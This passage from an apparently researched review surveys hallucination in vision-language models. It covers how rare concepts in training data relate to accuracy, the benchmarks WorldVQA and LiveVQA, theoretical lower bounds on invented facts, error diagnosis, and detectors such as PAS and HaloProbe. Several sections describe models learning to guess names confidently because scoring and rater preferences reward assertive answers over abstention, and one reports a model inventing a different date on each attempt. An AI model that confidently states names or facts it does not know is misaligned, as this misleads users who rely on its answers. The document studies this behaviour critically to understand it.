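They then compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. For CLIP, the relationship was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

Accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of matching pairs)

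Each tenfold increase in training pairs therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. If b were 10, going from 100 pairs to 1,000 would add 10 points. The next 10 points would require 9,000 more pairs, and the 10 after that 90,000 more.

Most concepts are at the low-frequency end of this curve, with more than two-thirds of them extremely rare relative to the size of the collections. The same concepts tended to be rare in every collection, with correlations between collections of 0.63 to 0.97, even though the collections had been gathered and filtered in different ways. Developers who all use web data will probably have many of the same gaps.

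To test models on rare concepts, the researchers collected 130,000 pictures of the 290 least frequent ones, such as eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. On this test, called Let It Wag!, 40 CLIP models were up to 20 points less accurate than on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object. The gap tended to be smaller for higher-capacity models.

These results are only indirect evidence about vision-language models. CLIP chooses a name from a list, so it doesn't have to generate the name and can't decline to answer. But many vision-language models use CLIP as their image encoder, and they learn names from similar web data. A language model may also have learned a rare name from text without learning what the thing looks like.

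In WorldVQA, Zhou and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing each question's difficulty with how common the answer's name is in the vocabulary of MetaCLIP, a project that built web training data for CLIP-like models. Questions that most of their five trial models got right mainly had common names as answers, while those that two or fewer got right more often had rare ones.

The researchers conclude that the questions are hard because the knowledge is rare, not because the pictures are unclear. People reviewed every hard question to check this, but the published evidence consists of fitted curves without a correlation coefficient. Word counts are also only a rough measure of how many captioned pictures of something exist. For example, one sample question is about the film *Your Name*, whose title is two very common words.

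*Salient Knowledge Pathways* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) reports a steeper decline in accuracy as entities become less famous, as measured by Wikipedia page views. It tested two systems on ViQuAE, a set of questions about named people, places and works in pictures. Accuracy was 74.3% and 71.1% for entities with more than 10,000 views a month, and 41.2% and 40.3% for those with fewer than 100.

This paper deserves little weight. It reports its own system's overall ViQuAE score as 37.4% in one table and 56.3% in another. The second figure seems to come from a larger model, but the larger model was less than four points better on a different test. Both systems also look up information while answering, so part of the decline may reflect how little the reference material contains about obscure entities rather than what the models learned in training.

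### Rarity or what comes with it

Famous things often look more distinctive than obscure ones and have more accurate captions, which could make models more accurate on them even if the number of training pictures had no effect. The Eiffel Tower looks like almost nothing else, while many small brown birds differ from each other by only a few markings. People are also more likely to caption a photograph with the right name if it shows the Eiffel Tower than if it shows one of these birds.

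Udandarao and colleagues took a collection of 200 million image-text pairs and removed the 50 million that most resembled the test data. A model trained on the rest was much less accurate overall, but it still did better on concepts that were more common in its training data. This trend therefore doesn't depend on near-copies of the test pictures.

In the other check, the researchers used models trained on 30 million artificially generated pictures and captions, with a different mix of common and rare concepts. Accuracy again rose with frequency. This is the stronger evidence, because changing how often a bird appears in the training data doesn't change how distinctive it looks. However, they still compared different concepts within one collection. Comparing accuracy on the same concept in two collections, one where it is common and one where it is rare, would separate the effects of frequency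 and appearance more cleanly.

Captions in web data do not always describe their pictures. The share of pairs in which the picture and caption had no concept in common ranged from 5% in LAION-400M to 36% in YFCC-15M, a set of Flickr photographs. Counting only matching pairs partly controls for this, but the image-tagging model used to find the matches may be least reliable on rare concepts. The trend also appeared when the researchers counted concepts from captions alone or from pictures alone, so tagging errors are unlikely to explain it.

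Frequency therefore probably matters in its own right, but these studies can't tell us how much of the decline it causes.

### Recent things and other regions

Some coverage gaps come from timing. Apple released the iPhone 17 Pro, which appears in WorldVQA, in September 2025, more than a year after OpenAI released GPT-4o. A model trained before the launch could have had millions of iPhone pictures in its training data, but none of this phone. It can describe the phone or name an older iPhone, but it can't have learned the right name from a picture of the finished product.

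Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested knowledge of recent things on a much larger scale in *Worldwide LiveVQA*. They collected 234,000 images from news outlets, YouTube videos and academic sites. The images date from August to December 2025 and cover ten languages. Their benchmark, LiveVQA-W, has 873,000 questions about 171,000 visual entities. Some questions ask what a picture shows, while others require several steps of reasoning across languages.

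Without web search, the 15 models tested did little better than random guessing. Most of them had probably finished training before the events in the pictures. But the combined result includes multi-step questions, which would be difficult even with familiar entities. A comparison with scores on similar questions about older news would show the effect of time more clearly.

Models that could search the web did better, but their accuracy in English was nearly double that in other languages, so current systems serve some users much worse than others. Part of this difference may come from what the search finds or how well the models read it, so it doesn't measure how much less the models had learned about other regions. Researchers could measure a regional coverage gap by turning search off and asking in one language about equally recognisable landmarks from different regions.

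Regional and temporal gaps can also overlap. A local event may be reported in one language within hours but reach English-language sites much later, or never. A model trained mostly on English pages could then miss the event even if its training data includes pages from the month it happened.

### An unfamiliar picture with a familiar name

When a model's training data has no good match for a picture, the model may output the name of something similar that appeared more often in the data. For example, the image encoder gives similar-looking buildings similar vectors, and the training images that produce such vectors are mostly paired with the name of the more famous building.

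A simple calculation shows how strong this pull can be. Suppose the visible details fit Mukden Palace three times as well as they fit the Forbidden City, but the training data contains 300 times as many pictures of the Forbidden City. The odds in favour of the Forbidden City are

300 × 1/3 = 100 to 1

The Forbidden City would be the right guess for a picture drawn at random from the training data. It's a bad guess for a tourist's photo from Shenyang, which is much more likely to show Mukden Palace, or for a benchmark that deliberately includes obscure entities. A model can therefore learn the frequencies in its training data correctly and still be wrong about most pictures of a rare building.

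This explanation fits many individual mistakes, but there is little direct evidence for it. Zhou and colleagues report how often models gave wrong names, but not which names they gave. Even if the wrong names were more common than the right ones, that wouldn't prove the explanation, because a model can only give names it has learned, and most of those are common. A better test would check whether the wrong name belongs to something that looks more like the picture than other equally famous things do.

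### Captions that name what the model cannot recognise

Training on detailed captions may also teach models to guess. In *Bridging the Visual Gap*, Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024) give the example of a photograph of a monorail in Las Vegas, with a caption that names the Sahara hotel in the background. A small model that receives a blurry version of the picture may be unable to read the hotel's sign, but training still rewards it for writing "Sahara". It may learn to name hotels even when it can't tell which hotel it sees.

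The researchers tested this with a method called KnowAda, which adapts captions to what a particular model can recognise:

1. A language model turns the details in a caption into questions, such as how many limousines there are.
2. The vision-language model answers each question several times.
3. If more than 20% of its answers are wrong, the detail counts as unknown.
4. A language model rewrites the caption without the unknown details, so that "the Sahara hotel" becomes "a hotel" and "three limousines" becomes "vehicles".

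The original human-written captions averaged 122 words and about six unknown details. The researchers trained three small models on either the original or the rewritten captions, then had people check the models' descriptions. With the rewritten captions, LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of false claims fell from 33.4% to 17.1%. But its descriptions also shrank from 109 words to 55, and the share of details from the human captions that they covered fell from 48.1% to 31.8%. PaliGemma's share of false claims fell only from 20.4% to 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance because people checked descriptions of just 20 pictures per model.

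The rewritten captions are also shorter, which could reduce false claims regardless of what the model has learned. To check this, the researchers trained LLaVA on captions with details removed at random. The table shows automatic scores from a much larger set of pictures, so the error rates differ from those above.

| Captions used in training | Claims that contradict the human caption | Human details covered | Average length |
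|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.2% | 33.7% | 109 words |
| Random details removed | 34.7% | 23.9% | 55 words |
| Unknown details removed | 33.7% | 25.8% | 55 words |

Removing details at random achieved about 93% of the reduction in false claims. Yanuka and colleagues take the remaining difference as evidence that unknown details are harmful, but that difference is only one percentage point. Random removal would have left many unknown details in place, so it should have helped much less if they were the main problem. Most of the improvement probably came from training the model to say less.

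The experiment also combines details the model never learned to recognise with details it cannot see clearly. Few of the details were names, so the results provide little evidence about entity hallucination.

Studies of text-only language models give clearer support. The best known is *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues. According to a later paper, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), they found that models hallucinated more as the share of new facts in their fine-tuning data rose. The effect took time to appear, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that hallucination can fall early in this kind of training and rise later.

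*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* also reports two findings that suggest how this happens. When a fine-tuned model gets a question it can't answer, its response resembles the answers to training questions that were also beyond its knowledge. If those answers all gave a name confidently, the model will tend to do the same. A model that has just learned a new fact also becomes more likely to produce the name from that fact in unrelated contexts. Both effects could plausibly occur in a vision-language model that learns new names from captions, but the paper's evidence comes from text.

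### When a wrong name costs nothing

Later training could teach a model to stop guessing, but common tests give developers little reason to do this. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Suppose two models can name the same 400 of 1,000 landmarks. The first declines to name the other 600, and the second guesses and gets 5% of them right. The first model's accuracy is 40% and the second's is 43%, so a developer who selects models by accuracy will pick the second, even though it gave 570 false names.

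The researchers found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks mark answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. They argue that adding a few hallucination tests would do little while the main tests still reward guessing. They recommend stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question.

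They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of the researchers and told it to respond only if it knew the date. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Human feedback may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that people who rate answers for training often prefer confident ones to hedged ones. A model trained on their ratings can learn to sound certain when it isn't. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues suggest that models are overconfident on WorldVQA because their training data lacks uncertain examples and their training favours assertive answers.

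This argument about incentives is plausible, but none of these papers tests it by training otherwise identical vision-language models under different scoring rules to see whether one invents more names. The ten benchmarks also test subjects such as mathematics, science and programming, so any effect on naming would have to carry over from other tasks.

### Facts that appear only once

Models guess for reasons besides how developers score them. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that some language models must invent facts even if every statement in their training data is true. Their theorem gives a minimum rate for these inventions, based on how many facts appear exactly once in the training data.

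It builds on a method for estimating how much of the world a sample has missed, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, each showing one entity, and 200 of them show an entity that appears nowhere else in the set. The estimate is

200 ÷ 1,000 = 20%

so about 20% of new examples from the same source will show an entity that is missing from the training set.

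This is because, for 200 of the 1,000 examples, the entity appears in none of the other 999. If we remove one example at random, there is a 20% chance that its entity doesn't appear in the rest. A new example should have about the same chance of containing an entity that isn't in the set.

The 20% is a share of examples, not entities. If the other 800 examples show 50 famous landmarks 16 times each, then 200 of the 250 entities, or 80%, appear only once. A test with one question about each entity could therefore have a much higher error rate than 20%. The estimate doesn't mean that the model will get those 200 entities wrong, because it may have memorised them. Their number only indicates how many other entities the model has never seen.

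To show how missing entities lead to invented facts, Kalai and Vempala assume that the model is calibrated, meaning that it produces facts about as often as they occur in real text. If a group of statements makes up 1% of real text, the model should produce those statements about 1% of the time. In the WorldVQA test, calibration instead means that the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

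Suppose that 20% of the facts in new text did not appear in training. A model that only repeated facts from training would not be calibrated, because it would produce them 100% of the time when they make up only 80% of the facts in new text. To be calibrated, about 20% of its statements have to be ones that were not in training. Nothing in training distinguishes the true statements of this kind from the false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

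The exact result holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

Hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible false ones) − 7 ÷ √n

where n is the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples, the last term is 0.22, which is larger than the 20% estimate, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With a million examples, it is only 0.007. If 20% of those examples still contain a fact seen once, and there are 30,000 possible false statements for each true one, a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate at least

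20% − 1% − 0.7% = 18.3%

of the time.

The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The facts are arbitrary, so no pattern in the training data reveals the ones that are missing. Birthdays fit this description, but sums do not, because a model can learn the rules of arithmetic.
- The training examples are independent samples from a world that does not change, and each contains at most one such fact.
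- There are far more plausible false statements than true ones.
- After training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. A version of the theorem relaxes this, at the cost of a weaker guarantee.
- The model writes freely, without a question to answer.

Facts that appear many times create no such minimum. If a model invents a famous landmark's name, this theorem offers no excuse for it.

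### Questions, abstention and evidence

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They count a training example as seen once only if its question appears exactly once with an answer other than "I don't know". If half of the 200 examples above had "I don't know" as their answer, only 100 would count, and the estimate would fall from 20% to 10%.

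When people caption a photo of a building they can't name, they usually leave the name out and rarely write that they don't know it. Web data therefore contains many examples of confident naming but few of people saying they don't know a name.

The new version needs more data before it guarantees anything useful. Its main error term is

(35 + 6 × ln n) ÷ √n

which is 11.8% for a million examples and 1.5% for 100 million. The researchers also showed that a calibrated model can come close to the minimum, so the theorem isn't hiding a much higher unavoidable rate.

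They also linked the result to a simpler task, in which a model decides whether a given answer is valid. Half of the answers are correct and half are random errors. When there are many possible wrong answers, a calibrated model makes errors at least about twice as often when writing its own answers as it does on this task. If it can't tell valid answers from errors at all, it will be wrong half the time on the simpler task, so nearly all the answers it writes will be false.

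A model can fail this task because its training data lacked the fact, or because the model is too weak to use the data it had. For example, its image encoder may lose the details of a moth's markings.

These results don't make hallucination inevitable. A program with a list of known answers could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never invent a fact. It wouldn't be calibrated in the sense the theorem requires, but users don't particularly need a model that imitates the frequencies of web text. Training after pretraining already changes calibration. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining but less well after reinforcement learning. The theorem therefore applies most directly to models fresh from pretraining, not to finished products.

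Experiments also suggest caution about using the formula to predict an exact rate. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested how hallucination relates to miscalibration and to the share of facts seen once. The numerical relationship varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so the paper focuses on the general pattern. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that a version of the theorem with fewer assumptions no longer guarantees anything once the training set is large enough compared with the number of possible unseen statements.

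### Applying the theorem to pictures

Kalai and colleagues mention that their definition of training data can include images, but their examples and proofs don't deal with problems specific to images. One problem is deciding what "seen once" means. Two photographs of Mukden Palace are never identical, so researchers would have to count how many photographs show the palace, rather than how many times the same photograph appears. A model might also fail to recognise that an aerial view and a close-up of a gate show the same place, so it could see the palace many times and learn little more than if it had seen it once.

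Pictures also contain clues that a birthday question does not. A model that has never seen Mukden Palace can still rule out the Eiffel Tower, and the roofs may narrow the answer to Chinese palaces. Names are therefore not fully arbitrary given the picture, which violates one of the theorem's main conditions. These clues may reduce the number of wrong guesses, but they can make the wrong guesses more convincing, because the remaining candidates all look like the building in the picture.

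The examples are not random samples either. Alibaba's Qwen team, for instance, intentionally included more pictures of prominent entities, while WorldVQA's annotators sought out obscure ones. The share of names that appear once in the training data therefore can't predict a model's wrong-answer rate on WorldVQA, even roughly.

A model that can't name what a picture shows can still give a useful general answer instead of saying "I don't know". For example, it can correctly call Mukden Palace "a Chinese palace" without having seen it before. WorldVQA marks such answers as wrong, so training a model to improve its WorldVQA score would teach it to replace some true general answers with guesses at a name.

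## Tracing a single error to its cause

The causes described so far are tendencies across thousands of answers, and any of them could explain a single wrong answer. An investigator needs to know which one did before choosing a remedy. If the investigator knows what the picture shows, asking the model a few more questions can narrow down the cause. Otherwise, the main evidence is weaker and comes from the model's probabilities and activations.

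### Questions that separate the causes

Vo and colleagues designed a procedure for questions that require recognising something in a picture and recalling a fact about it. It has four steps:

1. **Check recognition.** Ask whether the picture shows the true entity, then ask the same about three other entities of the same type. The model passes only if it says yes to the true name and no to the other three.
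2. **Check the effect of image quality.** Take a picture the model recognises and damage it in stages with blur, noise, compression and lower resolution. Repeat the question with the true name after each stage, and note when the model first fails.
3. **Ask the factual question.** If the model recognises the entity and answers correctly, there is no error to explain.
4. **Ask again with the name supplied.** Replace "What year was this actor born?" with "What year was Tom Cruise born?" and leave the picture in place.

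The second step creates bad pictures for research. Someone investigating a real failure on a poor photograph can instead repeat the first step with a clear photograph of the same thing.

| Recognises the entity | Original question | Question with the name | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in a clearer picture | – | – | Degraded image |
| No | – | – | Unknown entity |
| Yes | Wrong | Right | Fact known but not reached from the image |
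| Yes | Wrong | Wrong | Unknown fact |

In the palace example, the question was what country the complex is in, and the model answered "In Beijing". When the researchers asked whether the picture showed Mukden Palace, the model answered that it was the Forbidden City. The diagnosis is therefore an unknown entity. Beijing is in the right country, so a lenient marker who didn't check recognition first might have accepted the original answer and missed the misidentification.

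In the moth example, by contrast, the model recognised the species but placed the moth in North America, so the next step would be to ask where the Pale Tussock Moth is native to.

The recognition check is hard to pass by luck. A model that flips a coin for each answer passes with probability

½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16

and a model that always says yes never passes, because it accepts the three false names.

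Partial knowledge makes the test easier to pass. The researchers drew the false names at random from the same broad type, such as other landmarks or other mammals. A model that can tell only that a building is a Chinese palace could reject three landmarks from elsewhere and accept "Mukden Palace" because it sounds right. If it reliably rejects the false names but guesses at random on the true one, it passes half the time. For investigating a single error, it would be better to include the wrong name the model gave, here the Forbidden City, as one of the three false names.

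### Which failures are common

The researchers applied the procedure to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 Vision, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. They removed questions that any of the models could answer from a blank white picture, which left 2,116 about plants and animals and 4,863 about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. The table gives the range across the four models, excluding the artificially damaged pictures.

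| Outcome | Plants and animals | People, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Unknown fact | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |
| Fact known but not reached | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Correct answer | 20.8% at most | 34.9% at most |

The most common outcome was usually an unknown fact. Min and colleagues, by contrast, traced about three-quarters of wrong answers to misrecognition, but they used other models and questions, and their models had to produce a name themselves, which is harder than accepting the right name when someone offers it. The unknown-entity share therefore probably understates how often these models would give a wrong name, and it is not an entity hallucination rate.

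A lenient recognition check also affects the third row. If a model passes the check without being able to identify the palace, supplying the name will fix its answer, and the procedure will count the error as a failure to retrieve a known fact.

Vo and colleagues describe the labels as "operational diagnostics rather than ground-truth causal annotations", and they don't assume that every error has a single cause. An "unknown entity" label means that the model failed this check, but the name may still have been in its training data. The damaged pictures also leave out common problems in real photographs, such as bad framing, unusual angles and objects that block the view.

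### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

The researchers then tested whether a diagnosis could guide a remedy. They trained small classifiers to predict the type of failure from a model's activations before it answered. GPT-5 then carried out the matching remedy, and the original model answered again.

| Predicted failure | What GPT-5 does |
|---|---|
| Degraded image | Generates a clearer version of the picture |
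| Unknown entity | Names the entity and describes it briefly |
| Fact known but not reached | Puts the model's own name for the entity into the question |
| Unknown fact | Supplies one to three relevant facts |

Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. Qwen3-VL improved from 6.3% to 45.6% on plants and animals, and Qwen2.5-VL improved from 31.5% to 62.3% on the other set.

Much of this gain came from GPT-5's knowledge. In most of the eight model-dataset combinations, the largest share came from questions predicted to involve an unknown fact, where GPT-5 wrote out the missing information. GPT-5 also supplied the missing names. Rewriting the question was the only repair that added no outside knowledge, since even a repaired picture may contain details that GPT-5 filled in.

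The experiment compares these remedies only with giving no help, not with giving every question the same help, so it can't show how much the diagnosis contributed. One part of the diagnosis, separating unknown facts from facts the model failed to retrieve, was close to guesswork. The best classifier scored 53.5 on average, where random guessing scores 49.8 and a perfect classifier scores 100.

### Why a model can miss a fact it knows

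A model may recognise a glacier in a photograph, have learned from text which country it is in, and still name the wrong country. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) attributes this error to the order in which a model processes information.

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. When a question contains the words "Perito Moreno Glacier", the early layers can use the name to retrieve related facts, such as that the glacier is in Argentina. When the question shows a photograph of the glacier instead of naming it, the image vectors in some models only represent its identity in the middle or late layers, after the input has passed the layers that retrieve these facts.

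To test this, the researchers compared 14 vision-language models with text-only versions. For a model built on an existing language model, the text-only version was that language model. For a model trained on images from the start, it was the same model given the entity's name in text instead of a picture. Each vision-language model first had to name the entity in a picture from Wikipedia, and the researchers discarded the question if it failed. They continued until they had 1,000 usable questions for each model.

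Eleven of the 14 models answered fewer questions correctly when given a picture of the entity than when given its name. The table shows results for six of the 14, including those from a second test in which the models reasoned in writing before answering. When given a picture in that test, the models first described it and identified the entity.

| Model | Name in text | Picture | Name in text, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
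|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |

The drops of 16 to 18 points in the LLaVA models are too large to be due to chance, but some of the smaller drops, such as the two points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, could be.

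To find out at which layer an object's identity appears, the researchers trained a classifier on the activations at each layer of five models to tell 50 kinds of object apart. In three LLaVA models, the classifier's accuracy was poor in the early layers and rose sharply in the middle-to-late ones. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost little or no accuracy with pictures, the classifier was accurate from the early layers on.

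In a further experiment, the researchers intervened directly in the LLaVA models. For each model, they chose 100 questions that it had answered wrongly but its text-only version had answered correctly. They recorded the output of the text-only model's early layers for the entity's written name and copied it into the vision-language model as it processed the picture. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they copied the same output to random positions. The 35% figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the range of layers that worked best. Still, the difference supports the idea that these models lack information that the early layers would normally provide.

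The practical remedy is for the model to name the entity before it answers. With reasoning, Pixtral-Large's gap between text and pictures shrank from 12 points to one, but LLaVA-1.5-7B got slightly worse because its answers became less structured.

These results also raise doubts about the 13–21% of questions that Vo and colleagues label as known facts not reached. Gemma-3-12B is one of the models behind that figure, yet Venhoff and colleagues found no difference between its accuracy with text and with pictures, possibly because they required the model to name the entity, which excludes entities it only half recognises. The two groups also count differently. Vo and colleagues count questions answered correctly only from the text, while Venhoff and colleagues measured a net difference, which subtracts questions answered correctly only from the picture.

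### What the misnamed entities looked like

Venhoff and colleagues also checked whether discarding misnamed entities had biased their test. Pixtral-12B failed to give the expected name for about 24% of the pictures. The researchers read 100 of these cases and found four kinds of mismatch:

| Kind | Expected name | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Different wording | FotoArtFestival | 6 Foto Art Festival |
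| Similar entity | SS Monterey | RMS Mauretania |
| Too general | City Point, Wisconsin | Jackson County |
| Unrelated | Grand Palace Hotel | European Union |

Only the second and fourth rows are clearly entity hallucinations. The model made the same kind of error with the ship as with the palace. The hotel had a European Union flag on it, so the model probably identified the wrong part of the picture instead of inventing a name.

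The researchers found few unrelated answers and no obvious concentration in any subject. They don't report how many failures were of each kind, and they call wording differences both infrequent and one of the most common kinds. The audit therefore can't show what share of the 24% was invented. Anyone who measures entity hallucination by matching text should read a sample of the failures in the same way.

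### Flagging errors without knowing the answer

All of these checks require knowing the true name, but a user who has just received a description usually has no labels to compare it with. Researchers have therefore looked for warning signs in the model itself, and most use one of four sources.

One sign of a possible error is a low probability for the word the model chose. The word "bench" is more suspect at a probability of 30% than at 95%. But a familiar phrase can give a false word a high probability. Zollicoffer, Vu and Bhattarai (2025) add in *Diverging Towards Hallucination* that detectors often use only the first word of an answer and miss signals in the others.

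Another possible clue is attention to the image, though it doesn't always distinguish invented objects from real ones. *Same Attention, Different Truths* found that both can get about the same amount of attention, contrary to the theory that a model attends less to the image when it invents something.

Detectors can also examine the model's internal states. One method, Internal Confidence, checks whether the activations for any part of the image resemble the word the model wrote. Other methods train a classifier on activations from labelled examples.

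Finally, a detector can sample several answers to the same question and compare them. This would have caught DeepSeek-V3's error when it gave three different dates for one researcher's birthday. It won't catch a wrong answer that the model repeats every time, such as "Forbidden City", and it takes several times as much compute.

Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random hallucinated object as more suspicious than a random real one. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on image descriptions and on POPE's yes-or-no questions. The table shows two of them, one based on word probabilities and one based on image attention.

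| Model | Probabilities: descriptions → POPE | Image attention: descriptions → POPE |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72.6% → 81.1% | 80.9% → 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.4% → 80.8% | 74.2% → 70.1% |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 62.4% → 83.2% | 82.5% → 62.5% |

Attention worked better for descriptions, while probabilities worked better for direct questions, so an evaluator has to test a detector on the task it will be used for.

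Good results on objects also don't carry over to names. Vo and colleagues tested standard uncertainty measures, including some based on repeated sampling. On average, none beat chance by more than 2.8 points at identifying questions about entities the model didn't recognise, but a classifier trained on the activations for the image scored 86.7, where chance was 74.5.

### The Los Alamos score

*PAS* (Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues, 2025), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, proposes a hallucination detector that needs no training and no second run of the model. It starts from the idea that a model is less reliable when it depends on its own earlier words, and it measures this dependence with a Prelim Attention Score.

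When a model writes the word "bottle", it divides its attention among the image, the user's instruction, a marker at the start of the input, and the words it has already written. These four shares add up to 1. The score is the share that goes to the model's own words in the first layer, averaged over that layer's attention heads, each of which computes its own set of weights. A higher score means a higher risk of hallucination.

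The score had an average AUROC of 85.0% across three older models and two image collections, compared with 80.3% for a detector based on image attention and 62.2% for one based on the word's probability. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Seeing or guessing?* (2026) suggests that the method could eventually support checks in medical imaging and engineering diagrams, but the experiments covered only objects in descriptions of everyday photographs.

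The explanation for why the score works is also less well supported than its results. In the first layer, attention to the user's instruction was almost as good a warning sign as attention to the model's own words, with averages of 84.7% and 84.8%. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the shares of attention being linked, since one can rise only if others fall. A simpler possibility is that the score rises just because an object comes late in the description, when there are more of the model's own words to attend to.

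### HaloProbe

*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) shows how an object's position in a description can make attention misleading. LLaVA-1.5 attends more to the image on average when it names real objects than when it names hallucinated ones. At most positions in the description, however, it attends to the image as much or more when it names hallucinated objects.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose real objects get 10 units of attention early in a description and 4 units late, while hallucinated ones get 11 and 5. If 80% of real objects come early but only 20% of hallucinated ones do, the averages are

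Real: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8

Hallucinated: 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.2

Hallucinated objects get more image attention than real ones both early and late in the response, but less overall, because most of them come late, when attention to the image is low. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Repetition has a similar effect, because models attend more to the image when they first mention an object, and real objects are more likely to be mentioned again.

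HaloProbe therefore makes two separate estimates of the probability that an object is real:

- **g** uses only the object's position and how often the description mentions it.
- **f** adds the attention in each layer and head and the model's confidence. The researchers train it on data balanced so that position and repetition alone give no clue to the answer.

It then combines them:

Probability that the object is real = f × g ÷ (f × g + (1 − f) × (1 − g))

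Suppose the internal signals are discouraging, with f = 0.3. For an object mentioned early, g might be 0.95, which gives

0.3 × 0.95 ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 89%

For an object mentioned once near the end, g might be 0.6, and the result falls to 39%. The same internal evidence leads to the opposite conclusion because objects mentioned late are more often hallucinated.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, HaloProbe classified 90.0% of objects correctly and had an AUROC of 93.5%. Labeling every object real would be correct more than 84% of the time, so HaloProbe's accuracy is less than six percentage points above that baseline. Comparisons with earlier detectors are rough because those were tested on different images, in some cases ones chosen to provoke hallucinations.

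The flags were still useful for correcting descriptions. When GPT-5 removed the objects that HaloProbe had flagged, the share of Qwen3-VL's descriptions with an invented object fell from 24.8% to 12.2%. F1 stayed at 74.6%, so the method did not simply delete real objects along with false ones.

Unlike the Los Alamos score, HaloProbe needs labelled descriptions for training. It also depends heavily on two clues, position and repetition. On LLaVA-1.5, the per-caption hallucination rate after correction averaged 19.4% with the full method and 36.1% without those clues.

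### When the conditions change

An object's position in the text can be a clue only if false objects consistently appear late. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors, including the Los Alamos score, on six open models. They compared the detectors with a rule that ignores the picture and the words and rates an object as more suspicious the later it appears. The table gives the AUROC on 5,000 COCO pictures.

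| Model | Word probabilities | Image attention | Los Alamos score | Position alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 73.6% | 81.4% | 83.4% | 84.6% |
| InternVL2-8B | 65.8% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.5% | 79.3% | 77.1% | 74.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 67.3% | 76.2% | 74.9% | 72.7% |

Position alone beat all seven detectors on LLaVA-1.5-13B. On the newer models, the best detectors had a clearer advantage over position, but never more than about eight points.

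To test whether the detectors relied on position, the researchers deleted the sentences before an object and recalculated its score. This moves the object earlier in the text but also removes the content before it. As a control, they replaced the sentences with neutral text, which removes most of the content but keeps the object in about the same place. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position explained about 98% of the fall in the Los Alamos score and 93% of the fall in the image attention score.

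Another test kept each description but replaced its picture with a blank grey one. A detector that checks words against the picture should then stop working. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the Los Alamos score and the image-attention detector performed almost as well as before, while word probabilities and Internal Confidence fell to chance or below. The other models showed a few exceptions, where some detectors responded to both position and the picture.

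The position-based detectors failed when the researchers asked the models to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, as a blind user might when looking for something specific. False objects then appeared much earlier in the descriptions, and on LLaVA-1.5-13B both attention-based detectors did little better than chance. The size of the effect varied between models.

Chen and colleagues did not test HaloProbe, but the same request would probably cause problems for it. Its estimate g comes from ordinary descriptions, so HaloProbe would treat objects mentioned early as unlikely to be hallucinated. A developer could retrain only the part that produces g, using labelled descriptions written in the new order.

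Combining detectors may help more than choosing the best one. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, a simple classifier that used position and all seven detectors reached an AUROC of 89%, six points above position alone. Word probabilities improved the combination even though they were weak by themselves.

Another option is to test directly whether a word depends on the picture. Wen and colleagues' detector greys out the 30% of the image that the model attended to most, then measures how far the word's probability falls. A small fall suggests that the word didn't depend on that part of the picture. Combined with a measure of how attention shifts between layers, this test reached an AUROC of 82.6% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's descriptions, compared with 74.2% for the best other detector they tried.

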